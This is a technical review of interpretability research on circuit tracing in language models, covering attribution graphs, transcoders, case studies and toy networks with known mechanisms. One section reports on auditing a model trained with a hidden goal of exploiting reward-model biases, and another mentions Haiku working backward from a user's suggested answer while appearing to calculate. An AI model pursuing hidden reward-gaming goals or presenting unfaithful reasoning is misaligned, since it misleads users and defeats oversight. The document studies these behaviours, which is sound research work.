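Several interventions failed. On prompts that asked for five objects, amplifying the feature for "five" raised the average number from 5.3 to 6.4. Amplifying features for larger numbers produced more objects, but never the number on the label. Amplifying features for emptiness on prompts such as "a room without a cat" left the cat in most pictures. The labels described the text that activated these features, but were poor predictors of what amplifying them would do.

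### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a simpler substitute for image-classifying vision transformers. These models cut a picture into hundreds of patches and treat them like tokens, so a full attribution graph would be enormous. The residual replacement model leaves out the attention heads and MLPs and represents only the residual stream after each layer, using sparse autoencoder features averaged over the patches. Gradients estimate how strongly features in one layer influence those in the next. A circuit consists of the top few features in each layer, chosen by working backward from the predicted class.

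One of these circuits, for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, begins with features for green and later adds features for round shapes and round fruit. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists to the end.

The researchers observe that faithfulness and completeness depend only on the final output, so they added a measure of influence inside the circuit, which they call causality. They ablate the circuit's features in one layer and record the average percentage by which its features in later layers fall. On 1,500 images, with each score averaged over circuits of different sizes, they got these results:

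| Model | Causality, random features (%) | Causality, circuit (%) | Faithfulness, circuit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 35.6 | 54.5 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 33.9 | 54.8 | 85.1 |
| CLIP | 31.1 | 53.8 | 82.3 |

The circuits do clearly better than random features, but random features also do well, and the residual stream may explain part of both scores. The stream carries information forward unchanged, and the researchers found that strongly connected features in different layers often have very similar directions. Ablating the Granny Smith feature in layer 9 would therefore lower the activation of its near-copy in layer 10 even if no component between them had any effect. Similarly, constrained patching is almost certain to confirm direct edges.

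The measure also averages over many features and does not compare the size of each fall with the circuit's prediction. It shows that the selected features in earlier layers affect those in later ones, but individual arrows could still be wrong.

The researchers also used the circuits to find misleading cues. A circuit for a single picture showed that one classifier recognized freight cars partly by their graffiti. For each of seven classes, they ablated a feature that represented a misleading cue. The classifier's score for telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 would be perfect), while its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the features were labelled correctly and mattered for the answer. It doesn't test the rest of the circuit, because the ablation would have worked equally well if the arrows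 leading into the graffiti feature had been wrong.

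## Case studies on full-scale language models

Much of what researchers have reported about circuits in large language models comes from case studies. Each one explains how a model handled one prompt, or one kind of prompt, and supports the explanation with a few interventions that the researchers chose for the purpose. The best-known collection is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

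"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published case studies come from these successes. The paper calls them existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is. The fraction doesn't measure accuracy, because researchers can find a graph satisfying even when it is wrong.

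Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any perturbation, so they couldn't regroup the features to fit the results. They also gave most weight to changes in the model's output, since constrained patching forces some of the internal effects to agree with the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku could instead have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text.

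In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general ("say a capital"). The Texas and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive edges to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut here.

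They tested this by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give completions that weren't capitals.

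They then took the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they activated these features on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, but needed stronger injections when the replacement wasn't a US state.

A larger experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows that the swap is much better evidence than the inhibition. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried all 2,450 swaps between two US states. Swapping the labelled features changed the answer to the intended capital in 72.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features from the same layers. They ran the same test on three other kinds of question, and in three of the four kinds the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled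 ones did. Interventions on random features can therefore easily suppress "Austin", but they very rarely produce "Sacramento" in its place.

The swap still doesn't show how much the Texas features contributed to the original answer. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 5 logits, and the Texas features supply either 4 or only 1 of them. A swap that raises "Sacramento" by 8 logits relative to "Austin" changes the answer in both cases. The experiment shows that Haiku can use a representation of a state to find its capital, but on this prompt most of the lead for "Austin" might have come from the shortcut. Setting the Texas features to zero would give a better estimate of their share, although the estimate would be too low if error nodes also carry information about Texas.

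### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvises, starting the line without a planned rhyme and choosing one when it reaches the last word.

The graph for "rabbit" instead had an important group of features on the newline token, before the second line began. Features on the token "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features just before the end of the line.

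To test which token mattered, the researchers inhibited the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The model's final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also made a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line, where the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, as though the model were preparing for "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

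In the broadest test, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature before the second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This shows that the features can control how a line ends, but the injected word often doesn't rhyme, so the experiment replaces the normal process instead of following it. A strong "rabbit" feature might also make the model write about rabbits, and a short line about a rabbit could easily end with the word. Examining the features doesn't show which explanation is right, because they are ordinary word features and not specific to planning (the "green" feature is active on "green" in many kinds of text). One could test this by checking how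 often the injected word appears in the middle of a line, or by injecting related words that would make poor endings.

The suppression experiments are better evidence about what Haiku normally does, but the published details concern one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may lack the right features for the rest, or that the model doesn't always plan.

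### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this story into conditions that an experiment could show to be false. They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept t that meets both of these conditions:

- Forward planning: after n tokens of input, the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k > 1.
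- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits t.

Being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model plans its route to that word. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict several tokens ahead, but it doesn't need a plan. Forward planning, where a model represents a future word and later outputs it because of that representation, isn't enough either, because the representation may not affect the words in between. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, but it would probably write "is" next in any case.

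Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to test five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The work isn't fully independent of the original study of Haiku, since Ameisen worked on both and Hanna did the research in an Anthropic programme. But the models and code are open, so others can repeat the work.

In the simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it must already represent the next word, "accountant". All five models were right in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed "a", but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well in the cases that needed "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In the graphs, features for words such as "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

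Setting these planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". On prompts that the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raised the logit of "an" directly or through intermediate features. When they changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, so the intermediate features matter, as they do in the graph. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. This explanation is less plausible for another result, in which the models chose between "is" and "are" according to a number that came next, as in "Now there is 1".

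On couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time but seemed to start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme sound at the end of that line and injected features for a different sound. The largest model then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so it met the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written with and without steering, then steered the model toward the new rhyme as it completed each line. The steered lines should have been easier to complete with the new rhyme if the model had written them to suit it, but the success rates were about the same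 for both sets.

A few couplets did have features for a specific word before it was due, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers injected such features into prose, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word. This suggests that the models plan a few words ahead, but not a whole line.

The same test would be useful on Haiku. "Upon the meadow's verdant" seems written to end in "green", and one could measure how much more likely the unsteered model is to complete this line with "green" than to complete the original line with it.

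### Looking for the plan at the newline

In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the newline result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked at only one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme rather than the newline. Random features also had their strongest effect at the last token, though that effect was much weaker. A change there has the most direct route to the output. That can't explain the result on Haiku, where steering worked only at the newline.

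A word injected at the newline usually became the next word and then had no effect on the rhyme. With one CLT for Gemma 2 2B, it was the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples.

This was easy to miss because the count of successes included lines that started with "around" and later repeated it. With those lines included, the number ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like weak evidence of planning. Jacopin did a recount after seeing the data and found that, among lines that didn't contain the injected word at all, the number fell from 17 to 0. In the lines that Lindsey and colleagues print for Haiku, the injected word appears only at the end, so this problem isn't visible there.

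Jacopin found features by the words they promote, not from attribution graphs, so could have missed the features that represent a plan. A further test on Gemma 2 2B did not use features. It took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced one poem's whole activation at the newline with the other's. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference wasn't significant, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent.

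This fits the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen describe. If the model looks back for the rhyme only near the end of its line, changing the newline should have little effect, because the original rhyming word is still in the context. Jacopin stresses that none of this is evidence about Haiku, which may plan because it is larger.

The study also shows that steering results can depend heavily on details that case studies often leave out. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and Jacopin notes that the original study did not report a strength. In one model, injecting a different feature raised the target word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold, though still only to 0.009.

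### A story that fits one prompt

A graph for one prompt can't show how its features behave on other prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* illustrates this with the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found neurons in this model that compare years directly, promoting years later than a given starting year and suppressing earlier ones.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and made a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They ran about 100 versions of the prompt, each with a different starting year, and calculated how much every feature promoted each possible ending.

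One of the most influential features promoted years after about 12, whatever the starting year was. It would favour 62 even in a sentence about a war that began in 1790. It looked like a greater-than feature because, on the original prompt, a preference for large numbers looks the same as a comparison with 11. In ordinary text, it was also most active before large years, including one in Roman numerals.

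Another feature was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and it promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Many such features, each covering a different range, could together do what the known neurons do. The CLT would then give the right answers while dividing the computation differently. The Goodfire researchers hand-picked the features they describe, so the results don't show how typical either kind of feature is.

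### Why a reasoning model writes "wait"

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait". Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by further training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They didn't try to explain everything the MLPs do. Their transcoders, called adapters, learn only what the further training changed:

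MLP_reasoning(x) ≈ MLP_original(x) + T(x),

where T is the adapter. It has 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. In the version they studied most closely, an average of 1.4 features per layer were active on each token.

One graph covers a case in which the model correctly solved a competition problem and then wrote "Wait". The main causes of "Wait" were features that promote hesitation words, and these received input from features active on the formatting tokens around the user's question. The answer itself had no meaningful influence (70), and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt.

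This led to a prediction about a much larger set of features. Using fixed rules, Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that are active on formatting tokens. Together these are 2.4 per cent of the adapter. They removed the features from the full adapter, or added them to a hybrid model that had the original MLPs and the reasoning model's other parts:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
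|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid model | near 0 |
| Hybrid model with formatting features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid model with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid model with both groups | 8.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the two groups of features are necessary and sufficient for hesitation. Necessity was nearly certain to hold, as they partly acknowledge, because they had chosen most of the features for promoting the words they then counted. Adding the features was a more informative test. Either group alone had a small effect, but adding both had about five times the sum of the two effects, which supports the edge between the groups in the graph. Removing or adding 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

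Without both groups, responses were less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth, a mathematics competition.

Most of this evidence concerns the model with the adapter, which imitates the reasoning model. In the reasoning model itself, Hu and colleagues only partly suppressed the features, because full suppression made the text incoherent. Responses became shorter and slightly less accurate, but the published test didn't count hesitation words. The absence of doubt from the graph is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a check on the answer could have affected the output by changing attention patterns.

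### Looking for a hidden goal

Case studies could also help researchers audit a model for motives that its answers don't reveal. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model's training data described this bias, but the model was never trained to act on it.

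They trained a CLT with 10 million features on the model's pretraining data and found a feature that was active on text about these biases. It was also active on all 100 short conversations they tried, but the same questions activated it only once without the conversation format. The model seems to have come to associate the biases with its role as an assistant.

Inhibiting this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Before inhibition, the model ended an answer about law schools by telling the user to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of samples and to vote in 56 per cent. Inhibiting the features reduced these figures to 6 and 0 per cent.

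In a third example, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for soup. In the graph, this answer came mainly from features for recipes and only weakly from the bias features, perhaps because training had directly rewarded the model for recommending chocolate. But inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An intervention can therefore change an output through a path that contributed little to it. The Dallas case has the same unresolved problem.

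The researchers knew about the hidden goal before they looked for it, but an auditor usually wouldn't, and would have to decide which of the many features in a graph were suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about another case, in which Haiku worked backward from a user's suggested answer while appearing to do a calculation. They had a clear guess about what they would find, so they say the experiment doesn't represent harder audits. But they also tested the explanation that Haiku was working backward without changing any features. They varied the suggested answer, and Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

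### How labels and groups shape a story

All of these explanations depend on the labels people give to features, and interventions may not reveal a wrong label. For example, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled the addition circuit's lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Suppressing it on 36 + 59 would weaken the final 5 under either label. A sum such as 32 + 43 would distinguish them, because it also ends in 5 but shouldn't activate the feature.

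It helps to test a feature's label in a context that wasn't used to choose it. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18, which is good evidence for the corrected label.

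Narrow features cause a different problem, because different prompts can activate different features for the same concept. This probably partly explains why the twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" had no feature in common. Comparing graphs feature by feature can make the model's methods look more different across prompts than they are.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in their multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Grouping the features by meaning made the shared mechanism visible, but it also let the researchers decide which differences to ignore.

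### Grouping features automatically

According to Birardi and Paulo, an experienced researcher may need about two hours to read one graph by hand. Their alternative, probe prompting, groups features by how they behave on several related prompts:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them.
2. The program records where each feature in the graph is most active on each new prompt.
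3. Fixed rules give the feature one of four roles. It can detect one particular word, detect a family of related words, respond to a relationship across much of the sentence, or promote a coming word.
4. Features with the same role and name form a group.

The new prompts can correct labels that would have looked reasonable on the original prompt. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on the word "is", so a person might have labelled it a detector for "is". On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", but each time just before "capital". The rules therefore labelled it as promoting "capital".

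For the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B's graph had 1,182 features, and the method placed 458 of them in eight groups. With the graph scores modified to count only grouped features as explained, the automatic grouping scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human-made grouping of 21 features. Some of this advantage comes from including many more features, so the higher scores don't show that the automatic groups were easier to understand.

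Birardi and Paulo also scored the labels using state swaps. For each of the other 49 states, they tried to change the answer to "Austin" by suppressing the features for the original state and amplifying the groups for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked, and features chosen only by their influence worked for at most 6 states. The human groups were tested only for Texas, because the groups for the other states came from the automatic method in both cases.

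The method did less well on some other questions, with success rates of 77.8 per cent for book authors, 41.7 per cent for company founders and 18.9 per cent for painters' first names. Random features, used as controls, reached 7.6 per cent at most. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo took the best of seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, and they did the same for the random features.

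These swaps test labels well, but they are a limited test of circuits because they can include features that directly promote the new answer, such as "say Austin". Amplifying those features would produce the new answer even if the edges from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin were wrong.

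## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

In most of the tests so far, researchers had no independent record of how the network worked. They can get one by choosing a mechanism first and building a network that uses it. They then apply an interpretability method to the network and compare the result with the mechanism they chose.

A researcher can know a network's mechanism in advance by setting every weight by hand, compiling a program into weights, or training the network under constraints that make it follow a given plan. More control makes the researcher more certain of the mechanism, but it also makes the network less like a real language model.

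### A network with two steps

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

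g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e is 1 when a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. The other three work the same way, so e + f is 1 if the first XOR is true, and g + h is 1 if the second is. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
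| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the network's activations perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 took its input only from e, f, g and h and was active only on the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, like the real neuron.

With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT had no active features in layer 1. Instead, eight features in layer 0 wrote the correct values of e, f, g and h at layer 0 and of i at layer 1. Four responded to the combinations that make the expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

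This is possible because a single feature can recognize a whole input at once. The sum a − b + c − d is 4 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 on the other 15. A feature that computes this sum and has a threshold of 3 is therefore active on that input alone, and a decoder weight of 1/4 then gives i = 1. Three more features of this kind cover the other true cases. (The trained CLT combined its eight features in a slightly more complicated way.)

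An attribution graph built from such a CLT would show the inputs acting directly on i, with no path through e, f, g and h. An intervention shows this is wrong. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to 0 after layer 0 changes the network's answer to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but the shortcut features still give i = 1 because they take their input from before layer 0. Lange and colleagues confirmed that the network stops working when they cut the connection between its two layers.

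The Boolean network shows that a CLT doesn't have to follow the network step by step, even though it has to match the output of every layer. The CLT must produce the right output at layer 1, but it doesn't have to compute that output from the residual stream at layer 1.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty for a CLT depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length r to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length r√N. Using a separate feature for each layer would give a total length of Nr. The penalty for writing to four layers is therefore smaller with one feature, whose length is 2r, than with four features, whose total length is 4r.

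The tanh function in the penalty makes the difference larger. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a value of 2 inside the tanh, so its penalty is 0.964λ. If it writes equally strongly to four layers, the value becomes 4 and the penalty rises to 0.999λ. Four separate features would have a total penalty of 3.856λ. Additional decoders add far less to the penalty than additional active features do, so training favours an early feature that performs a later layer's computation in advance.

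One objection is that shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same thing. If a network checks n XORs instead of two, the two-step method needs 2n neurons in layer 0 and one in layer 1. The shortcut needs one feature for every input that makes the expression true, or 2ⁿ features:

| XORs | Neurons, two steps | Features, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
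| 30 | 61 | about 1.07 billion |

The toy model is an easy case for the shortcut because, with two XORs, the shortcut is no larger than the real mechanism. With 30 XORs, the shortcut wouldn't fit in even the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million features.

But the penalty depends on the number of active features, not the size of the dictionary. On an input that makes the expression true, the shortcut uses one active feature, while the two-step method uses n + 1. The penalty therefore still favors the shortcut as long as the dictionary has room for it. If the same holds in language models, larger CLTs could skip more steps. This would fit the earlier finding that larger CLTs were no better at predicting responses to perturbations, although that finding has other possible explanations.

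### Does it matter if the answers are right?

One reader of an early write-up of the study said they cared about unfaithful circuits only if these led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on values other than 1 and −1. The simplified shortcut above fails this test. On (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8), the network computes e = g = 0.6 and i = 0.2. The shortcut's sum is 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the shortcut gives i = 0.8.

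The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication take different steps, but both multiply any two numbers correctly, so no new input would distinguish them.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers to unusual questions can test the predictions directly. But an explanation used to check that a model did an intermediate calculation, or to change the model by editing one step, is wrong if it leaves that step out, even if it predicts every output.

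### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs skip steps in language models too, they should rely heavily on features in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which roughly 12 to 15 were active on average. They trained the PLTs jointly, with a shared loss, so the PLTs could also have used more features in some layers than in others. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features in each layer, while the CLT often had more than three times as many in layer 0 as in later layers.

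They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, using an open CLT and an open set of PLTs. In the PLT graphs, all layers contributed about equally to the most likely next token. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

We would expect both results if the CLTs skip steps, but a faithful CLT could also produce a milder version of them. If the model computes a feature early and then keeps amplifying it, a CLT merges this into one early feature, while PLTs need a new copy in each layer. The skew toward early layers is therefore evidence of skipped steps only if it is larger than merging alone would produce, and nobody knows how much skew merging produces.

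In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported preliminary evidence of another kind from open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as a sign that the connections across layers don't reflect the model's own computation. But the same correlations would also appear if neurons in several layers computed a feature together, because no single neuron would then match it.

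### Two accounts of a memorized licence

The most detailed comparison concerns the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in a lot of code. Gemma 2 2B has memorized it and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Lange and colleagues made graphs of this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, features that promote forms of "sell" work together with features that are active on lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. This suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorized correction. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features get most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1 that detect particular tokens or are active on nearly all text. Someone who saw only the CLT graph would conclude that the model looks up the licence as a whole.

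Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb features are specific to the licence. The features activated where expected on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features by a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a licence the researchers had made up, the same intervention produced forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

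This is fairly good evidence that general grammar affects the model's prediction on the licence, because the intervention was modest and its effect was specific. It doesn't show how much the original prediction depended on the verb features. Setting them to zero would test that better, as with the Texas features in the Dallas example.

Lange and colleagues point out that the CLT could still be closer to the truth, because nobody knows the model's real mechanism. The model may look the licence up directly, in which case the PLTs show an intermediate step that doesn't exist. Another reader objected that the CLT may just have failed to learn this one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts such failures and that they were working on more case studies. A single example can't show whether the failure is due to the loss or to chance.

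### What merging layers gains

CLTs also have advantages. Merging repeated features shortens paths (from 3.7 to 2.3 steps in the country-and-capital example) and reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If a PLT misses one feature in a long chain of copies, a researcher can't trace the chain back any further, whereas a CLT needs to capture only one feature for the whole chain. For example, if PLTs have a 90 per cent chance of capturing each feature independently, they capture a complete chain of seven only 48 per cent of the time.

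Merging copies and skipping steps look alike in the finished graph. In that example, the seven Copenhagen features were probably copies, so little is lost by merging them. But the CLT graph also omits the loop between the Copenhagen and Denmark features, which is an interaction between different concepts.

Lange and colleagues propose a way to distinguish amplification of a feature from a two-step computation. If an early layer and a later one write in the same direction, the later layer may only be amplifying the feature. If they write in very different directions, and the later layer depends on what the earlier one wrote, the model is taking two steps. A researcher can check this dependence by blocking what passes between the two layers. In the Boolean network, e and i have separate directions and blocking e changes i, so the test correctly identifies two steps.

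It would be useful to apply this test to Copenhagen and Denmark in the underlying model. If blocking the Copenhagen signal at a middle layer weakened the Denmark signal later on, the hidden loop would be part of the model's computation.

### A transcoder that memorizes what the model does not

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder for a single layer (PLT) can also learn the wrong mechanism, though the Boolean network might suggest otherwise. Olah presents the work as an informal note and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

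The network in this example returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It does this with two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Most of the numbers in the training data are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily finds the right neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on p and outputs p. The network does nothing special with p, so the transcoder had memorized p when the network had not.

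The sparsity penalty favors memorizing p because a single memorized feature can handle p correctly, which otherwise takes three active features, one for each of its nonzero numbers. In Olah's experiments, whether memorized features appeared depended on the penalty's strength multiplied by p's frequency in the data. They had begun to appear when p made up 5 per cent of the data.

A simple version of the memorized feature is

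y = p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

On p, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), but the feature's output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), because the feature uses a single value for three numbers that the network handles separately.

This complicates the example of the MIT licence, because we would expect a transcoder to memorize text that occurs many times in the training data. A feature for a memorized passage may accurately describe the model, or it may come from training the transcoder on the same passage too often. Checking the transcoder's training data for repeated text would help to distinguish these possibilities.

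### Matching the response to small changes

The error in Olah's example is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that Shabalin and Piotrowski used to compare transcoders with MLPs. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

| | Network | Memorized feature |
|---|---|---|
| Response of y₁ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response of y₂ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
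| Response of y₃ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs at p are identical, but six of these nine derivatives are wrong. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation. Instead, we can multiply both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalize the squared length of the difference between the results, because the average over many such vectors is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature, though some of the remaining features were still slightly wrong.

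A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty without learning the right mechanism, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. These features strongly affect the Jacobian but add little to a penalty based on activation strength. Olah found that using tanh in the sparsity penalty helped significantly.

A perfect match may also be undesirable if the network uses superposition. Suppose a network spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When this concept is present, the Jacobian contains one large response for it and nine small ones for the other concepts. Matching all ten would force the transcoder to copy the interference.

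This makes it hard to judge the Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A good transcoder for a network with superposition should score below 1, but nobody knows how far below. Comparing features within that layer is more informative. Nearly all of the similarity came from features that copied a neuron, so the other features match the MLP's responses poorly even relative to what this transcoder can do.

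### Many explanations of one small network

All of these comparisons assume that the network has one true mechanism. This seems safe with hand-set weights, because the person who set them knows what each neuron is for, but it is less clear for a trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations pass the usual tests in a network small enough to check every explanation.

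Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time.

They then counted the ways to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates. The same neuron often fits several descriptions. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. This neuron computes OR if values above 0.25 count as true, and AND if only values above 0.75 do. Both descriptions agree with its activations, provided the descriptions of later neurons change to fit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

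Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". For each step of an algorithm, they looked for neurons that represented its result. They tested a candidate by replacing those neurons' activations with their values on another input and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. A candidate was perfect if its output matched the algorithm's after every such change. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

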